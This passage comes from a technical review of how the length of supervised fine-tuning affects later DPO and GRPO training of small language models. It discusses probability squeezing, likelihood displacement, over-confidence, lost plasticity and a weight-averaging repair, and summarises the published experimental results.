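During DPO, the margin between the chosen and rejected answers kept growing, but both eventually became less likely, as did nearly every other response Ren and Sutherland tracked. To find out where the probability had gone, they fed the model each chosen answer one token at a time and recorded the log-probability of its top prediction at every position. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, faster than SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers, from −130 to −90. The top predictions don't necessarily form a good answer,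 or even a sentence, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that strengthening them may be why models repeat phrases after too much DPO.

They then compared DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, using the same learning rate for both stages. The probability of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO after ten epochs of SFT than after one. Rafailov, Finn and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2024. Part of the drop for the chosen answers may be because longer SFT had raised their probability further, leaving more room for it to fall. This can't explain the drop for the shuffled words, which SFT had already made less likely.

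This is the most direct evidence that SFT length affects what DPO does to a small model's probabilities. It fits the finding in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) that longer SFT narrowed the output of a 3-billion-parameter code model. But Ren and Sutherland did not compare the quality of the final answers after one and ten epochs, so their experiment does not show that the longer run produced a worse model.

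#### Adding rejected answers to SFT

If squeezing comes from lowering the probability of answers that are already unlikely, making those answers more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before ordinary DPO. Training on rejected answers can make sense because many of them are reasonable, and DPO makes them less likely again afterwards.

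Two versions of Qwen1.5-1.8B went through two epochs of SFT, one on chosen answers only and one on both chosen and rejected answers. Both then went through identical DPO. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two models' answers to up to 1,000 test questions, excluding answers that had degenerated into repetition. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model trained on both kinds of answer.

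| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra answers made the SFT model slightly worse and the DPO model better. Other responses also lost probability more slowly during DPO, as the squeezing account predicts. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the judges disagreed a lot and Claude's 51.5% after two epochs is close to an even split. Even without the extra answers, the DPO model after four epochs beat its own SFT checkpoint in 67.3% of the comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 64.1% of those judged by Claude.

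The fix kept SFT at two epochs but trained the model on twice as many answers. The experiment therefore supports changing which answers SFT makes likely, but provides little evidence about how many epochs to use. A constrained form of SFT may have a similar benefit. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports that constrained SFT kept a vision-language model's predictions more varied, as part of a method that reduced squeezing in later preference training.

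For the same reason, on-policy answers are preferable. A rejected answer that the model has just generated usually has a fairly high probability under that model, so lowering its probability should cause less squeezing. An over-trained checkpoint is most vulnerable to squeezing when the preference pairs come from other models or from people.

### Other reasons why chosen answers lose probability

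DPO can make chosen answers less likely even without a long SFT run. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, so the softmax terms cancelled exactly and the squeezing calculation above did not apply. They gave OLMo-1B one epoch of SFT, then used DPO to train it to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became much more likely. They also saw similar falls in base models without any SFT.

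Their explanation is that the two answers, "No" and "Never", are too similar. A language model computes a token's logit as the dot product of an internal vector for the context and a vector for the token. To separate "No" from "Never", DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning.

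Suppose two numbers describe each token, one for meaning and one for tone. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 2). Adding this to the context vector lowers the logit of "Never" by 5, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 4. The change makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it increases the logit of "Yes" the most.

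For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

They ranked the pairs in a public dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups.

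The effect can make a model less safe. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall.

A drop in the probability of chosen answers doesn't necessarily mean that SFT went on too long, because the preference pairs may be too similar. Ren and Sutherland note that the two explanations are compatible. SFT length might also affect the measured similarity, since the CHES score is computed from the checkpoint's internal vectors, but Razin and colleagues did not test longer SFT runs.

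Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, question whether a single-step analysis can explain a whole DPO run. They recorded a model's answers at the end of DPO. For each earlier checkpoint, they then calculated whether the upward pushes on chosen answers and the downward pushes on rejected ones were moving the model towards or away from those final answers.

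For Pythia-2.8B, on prompts like those in training, the upward pushes produced most of the change in the model's answers, and the downward pushes had no clear separate effect on the final answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the upward pushes moved the model towards its final answers early in training while the downward pushes moved it away, and later the roles reversed. Removing the downward pushes early in training lowered the model's win rate, so they were useful even while they moved the model away from its final answers. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late shift.

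These results are evidence against treating every downward push as damage or assuming that squeezing determines the course of DPO throughout training. They are consistent with the falling probabilities that Ren and Sutherland measured, because a model's final answers can become more likely while the chosen answers in its training data become less likely. Wang and colleagues also tuned their runs for stability and did not vary SFT length, so squeezing might still matter more after excessive SFT.

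### Is too little SFT just as bad?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argue that DPO is sensitive to its starting point, but their main concern is a model that has had too little effective SFT. They write $x_1$ for the chosen answer's probability divided by its reference probability, and $x_2$ for the same ratio for the rejected answer. The strength of the loss's pull on the chosen answer, relative to its pull on the rejected one, is

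$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_1}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

As DPO succeeds, $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ falls, so the ratio $x_2/x_1$ shrinks. If $x_1$ has doubled and $x_2$ has halved, the pull towards the chosen answer is a quarter as strong as the push away from the rejected one. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO trains a model to avoid bad answers more easily than to produce good ones, and therefore relies on SFT to make good answers likely first.

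They then plotted the gradients for all combinations of the chosen and rejected answers' probabilities. When both answers are unlikely, the gradients mainly lower the probability of the rejected answer and do little to raise that of the chosen one. When both are very likely, the gradients are small and training could be slow. They argue that poor SFT can leave a model in either region.

The map is weaker evidence than it looks. Feng and colleagues drew it with both reference probabilities set to 1, which in effect removes the reference policy. In ordinary DPO, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both start at 1, whatever the checkpoint. They also drew the map as if training could change the two probabilities directly. In a real model, training acts through the logits, where the initial gradient is the same for every checkpoint, and the starting probabilities determine how much that gradient changes them. Feng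 and colleagues ran no experiments to test the argument.

Their general point is still reasonable, and it applies to both too little SFT and too much. An under-trained model may give both answers low probability because it hasn't learned to respond to the prompt, while an over-trained one may do so because it puts nearly all its probability on something else. In the "Paris." example, the pair started at 0.015 and 0.005. An under-trained model could start with the same two numbers, with the remaining 0.98 spread over irrelevant continuations. DPO would have difficulty in either case, but more SFT would help only the under-trained model.

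The claim that long SFT leads to a worse model after DPO is an inference. Ren and Sutherland proved that, in a simple classifier, a single update that lowers one answer's probability raises that of the most likely remaining answer. In real models, they measured a faster loss of probability after longer SFT. Neither result shows that the final answers get worse, or after how many epochs this would begin. Longer SFT can also help. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), DPO detected software vulnerabilities more successfully after five epochs of SFT than after one. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), changing the point at which training switched from SFT to DPO changed a model's accuracy at recognising paraphrases by less than one percentage point.

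## Experiments on SFT length before training on fixed preference pairs

Three studies of small models tested directly for over-training by running DPO after SFT runs of different lengths, and their results differ. A chat model did best after one epoch of SFT, a model that looks for security flaws in software did best after five, and a small classifier did about equally well after three and nine.

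### One epoch or several?

The case for short SFT comes from Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran SFT on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a public set of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various other models that GPT-4 had rated. They used the top-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

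They varied SFT and DPO from one to three epochs each and scored the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. The best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. It was already overfitting badly after one epoch of DPO, with perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but more DPO still improved its answers. When SFT had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO made the model worse.

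We would expect this pattern if long SFT makes a model benefit less from DPO, but the differences were small. The model scored 7.00 after one epoch each of SFT and DPO, and the final Zephyr, with two more epochs of DPO, scored 7.34. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 is biased towards long answers and towards models trained on its output.

They also tried more SFT as a substitute for DPO. A second epoch of SFT, on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers, lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 6.19, while an epoch of DPO on the same dataset raised it to 7.00. The second SFT epoch used different data from the first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT length, but it does show that the benefit of DPO came from more than exposure to better answers.

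Youpeng Li, Fuxun Yu and Xinda Wang found the opposite in *From SFT to RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B to detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Each test item contains vulnerable code and its developers' fixed version. To score, the model must correctly identify the flaw and its cause in the first version and recognise that the flaw is gone from the second. The SFT examples were written-out reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 that a judge model had filtered for correctness.

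DPO scored 34.9% higher, in relative terms, when it started from the five-epoch SFT checkpoint rather than the one-epoch checkpoint. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one loss, scored 14.5% higher from the five-epoch checkpoint. ORPO scored higher than DPO after one epoch of SFT but lower after five.

Relative gains look large here because the scores were low. In the final comparison, the original Qwen3-4B solved 7.45% of the items, the SFT model 14.95%, the ORPO model 15.13% and the DPO model 16.94%. If that DPO model started from the five-epoch checkpoint, the DPO model that started from the one-epoch checkpoint would have scored about 12.6%, which is lower than the SFT model's score without any DPO. Most of the benefit of longer SFT therefore probably came from SFT itself. One epoch was too short for the model to learn the task fully, and DPO added only about two points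 after five epochs.

Li and colleagues also ran GRPO from the same series of checkpoints. Some SFT was essential, since GRPO on the original model did much worse. But the five-epoch checkpoint, which was the best start they found for DPO, was over-trained for GRPO. The model that started from it scored 9.1% lower, in relative terms, than the one that started from three epochs, and the share of items it solved at least once in eight attempts also fell sharply.

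Unlike DPO, GRPO needs the model to produce correct answers during training. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a real flaw in which code uses the result of a memory allocation without checking that it succeeded. The GRPO model that started from three epochs of SFT accounted for a possible allocation failure and found the flaw, while the one that started from five epochs missed it. One example can't establish the mechanism, but the drop over eight attempts also supports it.

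### When the preference pairs repeat the SFT labels

Yuming Feng and Christy Yang tested much longer SFT on a much smaller model in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. In each preference pair, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label the rejected one.

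| Training | Best validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| DPO after 3 epochs of SFT | 89.77% |
| DPO after 9 epochs of SFT | 90.05% |

The later switch to DPO scored 0.28 points higher, a difference of about 113 of the 40,430 validation examples. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and don't treat the differences as statistically significant. They had also tuned the DPO learning rate and $\beta$ on the nine-epoch checkpoint, which may have favoured it. Nine epochs of SFT did no visible harm, but these results don't establish that they helped.

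There is a more serious reason not to generalise from this result. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print leaves out the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y^- \mid x)]\big)$$

If their code follows this formula, the SFT checkpoint provided the starting weights but was not the standard against which DPO measured change. And with only two possible labels, the formula is almost the SFT loss. Let $z$ be the correct label's score minus the wrong label's. The softmax gives the correct label a probability of $\sigma(z)$, so the two losses are

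$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta z)$$

They differ only in that the second multiplies $z$ by $\beta$, which was 0.2. On this reading, "DPO after nine epochs of SFT" was more SFT with a gentler loss and a lower learning rate. That would explain why DPO alone almost matched SFT alone, a result Feng and Yang attribute to the similarity between their preference data and their labels.

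Their data on overfitting are more informative. They trained the same model on three amounts of data:

| Training examples | Epochs | Training loss | Validation loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,830 | 40 | 0.033 | 0.770 | 78.7% |
| 28,300 | 15 | 0.123 | 0.403 | 83.9% |
| 283,000 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 88.7% |

More data narrowed the gap between the two losses and raised accuracy. The number of epochs also varied, but more data still gave higher accuracy at equal training time. Two epochs on the full set reached 86.8% in about 14 minutes, while ten epochs on a tenth of it reached 83.3%. Kopiczko and colleagues found that more epochs on less data worked better for long reasoning examples, perhaps because repetition taught those models to finish their answers, which a classifier doesn't need to learn.

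Feng and Yang used the full dataset for all their handoff experiments, so they never ran DPO from the badly overfitted model in the top row. That case would most interest a developer with a few thousand examples.

GPT-2 trained for 30 epochs on a very small dataset of 131 Shakespeare sonnets and learned to continue a sonnet from its first three lines. For DPO, Shakespeare's own continuation was the chosen answer and one of the model's was the rejected answer. The score, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters the output shares with the original poem.

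DPO raised the score by 0.19 when the pairs came from the sonnets used in SFT, and by 0.28 when they came from sonnets that SFT had not used. In a third version, Feng and Yang kept up to five rejected continuations for each prompt, which increased the number of pairs from 65 to 325 without adding prompts. DPO then did not improve the score at any epoch. The SFT model's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.28 between random seeds, so none of the gains is clearly more than chance. SFT length did not vary here either, and overlap with Shakespeare's text is a poor measure of a new continuation's quality.

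The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA made a bigger difference than the handoff from SFT to DPO. After three epochs on the Quora task, full fine-tuning reached 89.24% and the best of three LoRA ranks reached 86.34%. LoRA was also no faster on the hardware used. The experiments used only one learning rate for each method, so this is weak evidence about LoRA in general. DPO then improved the converged LoRA model by 0.78 points and the fully fine-tuned model by 0.18, perhaps because the LoRA model had more room to improve.

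### DPO with little or no SFT

Skipping SFT is the extreme case of an early handoff, and for chat models it usually fails. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO directly to Mistral 7B, the model scored 4.76 on MT-Bench and had a 30.8% win rate against an older OpenAI model, compared with 6.64 and 85.7% for SFT alone. The model could still reason. When asked about a runner who overtakes the second person in a race, it correctly said the runner would now be second, but then it kept printing the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Much of what it lacked was the chat format, including when to stop.

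*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with Mistral 7B and four preference methods. DPO without SFT again did badly on MT-Bench, but KTO and CPO did about as well without SFT as with it. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and CPO drops the reference policy and includes an SFT term in its loss.

Methods with an SFT term may need less separate SFT because that term already provides some. ORPO also has an SFT term, and *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that ORPO seemed to depend less on an SFT starting point than DPO did. *RL Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, a student project by de Bruijn, Liu and Jayram, found that ORPO consistently did better than DPO and three other methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The project leaves training for several epochs to future work, so it provides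 little evidence about how long SFT should last.

Much more evidence exists on how many SFT examples a developer needs. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They fixed the total number of training examples and varied the split between SFT examples and preference pairs. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

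With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, SFT alone gave the best results. With more, it was usually better to put most of them into preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. But skipping SFT entirely gave worse results, especially in mathematics, where giving it less than 10% of the examples improved results by 15% to 20%.

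Raghavendra and colleagues examined 50 answers by hand to see why. The base model often answered a mathematics problem with only a word or phrase, even when told to reason step by step. DPO keeps the model close to its reference policy, so starting from the base model discouraged the worked solutions preferred in the data. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens this constraint, helped slightly. A small amount of SFT moved the reference policy itself to the right format.

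All these runs used LoRA and two epochs per stage, so they don't show the effect of repeating the data. More SFT data also meant less preference data, so a poor result for a large SFT share may only reflect having fewer preference pairs. The runs support the view that DPO needs a short SFT stage first to teach the format, but they are not evidence that a longer stage is harmful.

### Why do the results disagree?

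The three studies that varied SFT length differed in almost everything else:

| | Zephyr | Vulnerability detection | Quora questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT data | About 200,000 conversations | Reasoning about code, from 15,594 training samples | 283,011 labelled examples |
| Source of the preference pairs | Other models | The SFT model | Correct and wrong labels |
| What is scored | GPT-4's grade for a chat answer | Finding a flaw and recognising its fix | Choosing one of two labels |
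| Better SFT length | 1 epoch (of 1 to 3) | 5 epochs (of 1 to 5) | 9 epochs, barely ahead of 3 |

Epochs are a misleading unit for comparing the two experiments. At one SFT example per code sample, five epochs of vulnerability training would cover at most about 78,000 examples, fewer than half as many as Zephyr was trained on in one epoch. Zephyr also had less to learn, because it needed to hold a conversation using knowledge that Mistral 7B mostly had already. By contrast, Qwen3-4B initially solved few of the security problems and was still improving at the fifth epoch. Five epochs was therefore probably not excessive SFT for the vulnerability task, at least as preparation for DPO.

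The right stopping point also varies between narrow tasks. *THaLLE* (2024), a technical report on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models for finance exams, found that SFT usually converged in one to three epochs and then began to overfit. DPO overfitted more slowly, which the report attributes to the reference policy. Those experiments used SFT and DPO as alternatives, not in sequence.

The breadth of a test also affects scoring. A chat benchmark covers tasks such as writing, role-play and mathematics, so a model that has settled into one way of answering is likely to lose marks somewhere. A vulnerability detector can answer every question in the same style without penalty. In the Quora task, accuracy depends only on which label scores higher, so a model that gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% gets the same credit as one that gives it 60%. Neither test would quickly reveal over-confidence,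 although under GRPO it did show up as fewer items solved in eight attempts.

The source of the pairs may matter just as much, because the squeezing effect should be weaker when the model wrote the rejected answers itself. Zephyr's pairs came from other models, whereas Li and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from the SFT model and had a judge sort them into chosen and rejected.

Sampling pairs this way could also have favoured the longer SFT run by giving it preference data on more of the hard questions, if Li and colleagues drew fresh pairs from each checkpoint. A question yields a pair only if at least one of the eight answers is right and at least one is wrong. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of answering a hard question correctly after one epoch and a 15% chance after five. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight is then 34% after one epoch and 73% after five.

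These explanations are plausible, but none of the three studies varied both the source of the pairs and the length of SFT. An experiment to help distinguish between the explanations would run DPO from the one- and five-epoch checkpoints, once on each model's own pairs and once on a shared set from another model.

DPO's settings could also account for some of the disagreement. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they estimated that the best combination would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons and the SFT checkpoint in 73.3%. The worst combinations were worse than the SFT checkpoint. A badly chosen learning rate can therefore make a model worse during DPO, just as over-training can.

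The best DPO settings changed with model size and preference dataset. They might well change with SFT length too, but Mahadik and colleagues kept SFT the same when they compared DPO settings, and they leave tuning the two stages together to future work. Zephyr's decline after longer SFT may therefore reflect a learning rate that suited the one-epoch checkpoint but not the others. The same problem could affect Feng and Yang's comparison in the opposite direction. A fair test would tune DPO separately for each SFT checkpoint, which multiplies the number of training runs and is presumably why such tests are so rare.

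### Did longer SFT damage general ability?

None of the three studies tested whether more SFT makes a model lose other abilities. Tunstall and colleagues tested the finished Zephyr for regressions in general knowledge, science, common sense and truthfulness, but they compared it with other developers' models, not with versions given more SFT. The other two measured performance only on their own tasks.

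Saeidi and colleagues compared preference training on Mistral 7B with and without SFT beforehand. After DPO, the model scored 63.14% on the knowledge test MMLU without SFT and 59.88% with it. SFT alone gave 60.92%. With the other three preference methods, the model also scored higher without SFT, by 2.6 to 3.5 points. This suggests that SFT on chat data made the model lose some knowledge, or at least some ability to show it on a multiple-choice test, and that preference training did not restore it. But the study compared one SFT run with none, so it can't show whether a longer run would have caused a larger loss.

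It also shows why the choice of test can decide which handoff looks best. The DPO model without SFT scored higher than the other model on MMLU, even though it was poor at conversation. Mahadik and colleagues found a similar conflict within DPO. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the learning rate that gave the best chat scores was a fifth of the one that gave the best average on seven tests of other abilities, including science, mathematics and following precise instructions.

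## Over-confidence and lost plasticity before reinforcement learning

DPO can train a model on an answer it would almost never give, but GRPO can train it only through differences in reward among its own answers. These differences may be rare if long SFT has made the model over-confident.

Plasticity is how readily further training can improve a model. The term comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which networks that had trained for a long time gradually adapted less well to new training signals. Lost plasticity differs from forgetting because a model can keep everything it has learned and still be hard to improve.

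### Why a confident model gives GRPO less to learn from

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem, and GRPO samples $g$ separate answers, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The chance that all of them earn the same reward is

$$P(\text{tie}) = p^g + (1-p)^g$$

Take two models that both get half of their first attempts right. One has an even chance on every problem, while the other nearly always solves half of the problems and nearly always fails the rest. With groups of eight, they give GRPO very different material:

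| | Varied model | Over-confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 50% on every problem | 98% on half, 2% on the other half |
| Average Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Groups in which all eight answers tie | 0.8% | 85.1% |
| Groups GRPO can learn from | 99.2% | 14.9% |

These models have the same first-attempt accuracy, but the over-confident one produces less than a sixth as many useful groups. Half of its tied groups contain eight correct answers, which does little harm. The other half contain eight wrong answers, so there is no correct answer to reinforce.

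GRPO strongly reinforces a correct answer when it is the only one in its group. In a group of eight, the average reward is then 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. But such groups are rare when the model has a 2% chance of answering correctly. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general rule that the gradient scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, which is highest on problems the model solves about half the time.

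Tied groups can also weaken the signal from other groups, because the loss is often an average over the whole batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes training an agent when about 40% of the attempts in the batch had zero advantage. Stopping some attempts early cut this share to about 28% and made the gradient 1.16 times as large.

### Longer SFT on a small code model

Siddharth Aphale and Kelly Liu tested this account on code, where the reward depends on whether a program passes its tests. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 problems and saved five checkpoints. They then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, with groups of eight, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

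| SFT epochs | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Highest Pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best Pass@1 before GRPO was the worst place to start, though how much worse is unclear. The gap between the best and worst checkpoints was 32.5 points in the fourth column, which is based on 20 samples per problem during training, but only 9 points in the last column, which is based on a more thorough evaluation with 128 samples. In the more thorough evaluation, 1.9 epochs did better than one, and all five models had a lower Pass@10 after GRPO than before it, so even the best starting point led to a narrower model.

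Aphale and Liu calculate that more than half of all groups of eight tie once a model's success rate falls below 8.3%. In one run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, Pass@1 fell from 18.7% to 2.0% by step 200, at which point about 85% of groups would tie. Ties explain why the model stayed stuck, but not why it got worse in the first place. At the initial 18.7%, only about 19% of groups would tie if every problem were equally hard, though the true share was probably higher because the model could solve some problems reliably and others hardly ever.

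Doubling the number of sampled answers to 16 per group only halves the success rate the model needs, from 8.3% to 4.2%.

The same procedure did not harm DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in this way. Longer SFT lowered its entropy too, but its Pass@1 was between 35% and 41% at every checkpoint, well above the threshold. The four checkpoints that went through GRPO all finished with a Pass@10 between 84% and 88%, slightly higher than before. Apparently, a model that is fairly good at a task can lose some variety and still produce enough mixed groups.

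Raising the entropy again isn't enough. Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, which spreads part of the target probability evenly over the whole vocabulary during SFT. On the 5.8-epoch checkpoint it raised Pass@1 to 60.0%, the highest in the study, but Pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 21.4%, the lowest. They attribute this to the added probability going to arbitrary tokens rather than to other sensible ways of writing the program.

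*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* introduces a form of SFT that limits how far training moves the model, and tests it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained this way kept a higher entropy throughout reinforcement learning and ended with better scores than models trained with ordinary SFT. The method changes more than entropy, though, so the comparison doesn't show that higher entropy caused the better scores.

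### Two epochs of SFT or thirty-two

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed study of lost plasticity in a small model, *When RL Fails after SFT*. They used EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data excluded their planned tests. They trained it on 100,000 mathematics examples and compared the checkpoints after two and 32 epochs. They kept the learning rate constant and used no weight decay (a common setting that pulls weights towards zero), so the checkpoints differed only in how long SFT had lasted. They chose these settings to bring out the full effect of over-training, and an ordinary run with a falling learning rate might do less damage.

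After 32 epochs, the training loss had fallen from 0.111 to 0.002 and token entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. If the model chose between only two tokens at every step, an entropy of 0.184 would mean it picked the less likely one about once in 22 tokens, and 0.024 about once in 280. At the lower entropy, a short solution might include the less likely token only once.

The 32-epoch model scored slightly higher than the two-epoch model on its first attempt at MATH-500, a set of competition problems (15.8% against 15.2%). When Liu and colleagues allowed several attempts, its score rose by only 11.2 points, while the two-epoch model's rose by 15.3. The two-epoch model could therefore solve more of the problems at least some of the time.

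They then ran GRPO from both checkpoints with identical settings, sampling eight answers per prompt. They tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems and three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. The table gives average scores as percentages and includes a repaired version of the 32-epoch model.

| Starting checkpoint | Mathematics, before → after GRPO | Other tests, before → after GRPO | Overall, before → after GRPO |
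|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 10.8 → 20.0 | 7.4 → 14.1 | 9.1 → 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 11.8 → 17.5 | 8.3 → 12.2 | 10.0 → 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, repaired | 8.1 → 19.7 | 2.8 → 15.3 | 5.4 → 17.5 |

Before reinforcement learning, the 32-epoch model scored higher than the 2-epoch model, even on the tests outside mathematics. A developer checking for forgetting would have found no sign of it after the extra 30 epochs and would have picked the 32-epoch checkpoint, which went on to gain 4.9 points, while the 2-epoch checkpoint gained 7.9. This is a clear example of the misleading SFT scores that Kang and colleagues warn about.

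On two of the other tests, however, both models scored below 14% before GRPO, while guessing would score about 25%. At this level the tests mostly measure whether the model gives a usable answer at all, so they can't establish that its knowledge survived. Liu and colleagues also compare the two SFT checkpoints with each other and not with the base model, so both may have forgotten something. The comparison does show that a loss of plasticity can occur without a lower score.

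#### What changed inside the model

Two epochs of SFT changed the weights moderately and fairly evenly. Thirty-two epochs changed them much more and moved a few weights extremely far. GRPO then made comparatively small changes, so it did not undo these shifts.

During GRPO, the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the two-epoch model, yet its weights moved less and its reward improved less. If tied groups were the whole explanation, its gradients should have been smaller. The gradients may have kept changing direction. The optimiser, AdamW, averages recent gradients and scales the result by their typical size, so gradients that cancel each other produce small steps however large they are.

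Liu and colleagues conclude that over-training had moved the model into a sharp region of the loss landscape, which would fit the large gradients. But they infer this from the size and unevenness of the weight changes and did not directly test how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

#### Averaging with the base model and resetting neurons

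Their repair, called Rejuvenation, starts by averaging the over-trained weights with those of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fuse}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{over}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

The default $\alpha$ of 0.5 halves every change that SFT made, including the extreme ones. For example, a weight that SFT moved from 0.10 to 0.50 goes back to 0.30.

The second step targets the neurons most responsible for the over-confidence. Liu and colleagues run the base and over-trained models on the same example answers and find the tokens where their entropies differ most. Many of these are linking words, where a solution could take a different direction. For each of these tokens, they estimate how much each neuron contributes to the token's score and reset the top 1% of neurons to their base-model values. The whole repair takes about three minutes on one processor but requires a copy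 of the base model.

The repaired model was by far the worst of the three before GRPO, at 5.4%, and the best afterwards, at 17.5%. Most of the benefit came from averaging, since the final score was still 17.0% without the neuron reset, compared with 14.9% with no repair. Resetting 0.5% of neurons per token gave 16.7%, slightly worse than resetting none, while 2% gave 17.3% and 4% gave 15.6%. These differences are small and there is no measure of variation between runs, so it is unclear whether the reset helps.

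The choice of $\alpha$ is a trade-off. When Liu and colleagues used averaging alone and raised $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.6, which keeps more of the SFT model, the final mathematics average rose from 18.5% to 19.7%, but the average on the other tests fell from 15.0% to 11.9%. They chose the default settings using results on the same tests they report, so the 17.5% is probably slightly too high.

Applying the repair to the two-epoch checkpoint, which wasn't over-trained, also raised the final overall score, from 17.0% to 17.6%. The mathematics score fell by 1.1 points, while the score on the other tests rose by 2.2. Some of the repair's benefit therefore seems to come from restoring general abilities of the base model, and not just from reversing the effects of excessive SFT. On mathematics alone, two epochs of SFT with no repair did as well as 32 with the default repair.

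A second experiment, with Qwen3-8B acting as a customer-service agent, gave weaker support. On retail tasks, the model succeeded 78.3% of the time when GRPO started from the moderately trained checkpoint, 70.3% from the over-trained one and 77.0% from the repaired one. On airline tasks, the over-trained model did best, at 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for the moderately trained model and 17.5% for the repaired one. Liu and colleagues write that the repaired model matched or exceeded the moderately trained one on both kinds of task, but its retail score was 1.3 percentage points lower.

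### Which checkpoints can reinforcement learning restore?

Reinforcement learning can sometimes restore abilities that SFT has damaged, but the result depends on when it starts. Jin and colleagues ran it from many checkpoints of their models trained on the card game. With the 11-billion-parameter Llama model, PPO recovered accuracy under the changed rule for jacks, queens and kings only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. PPO rarely did better than the best earlier SFT checkpoint.

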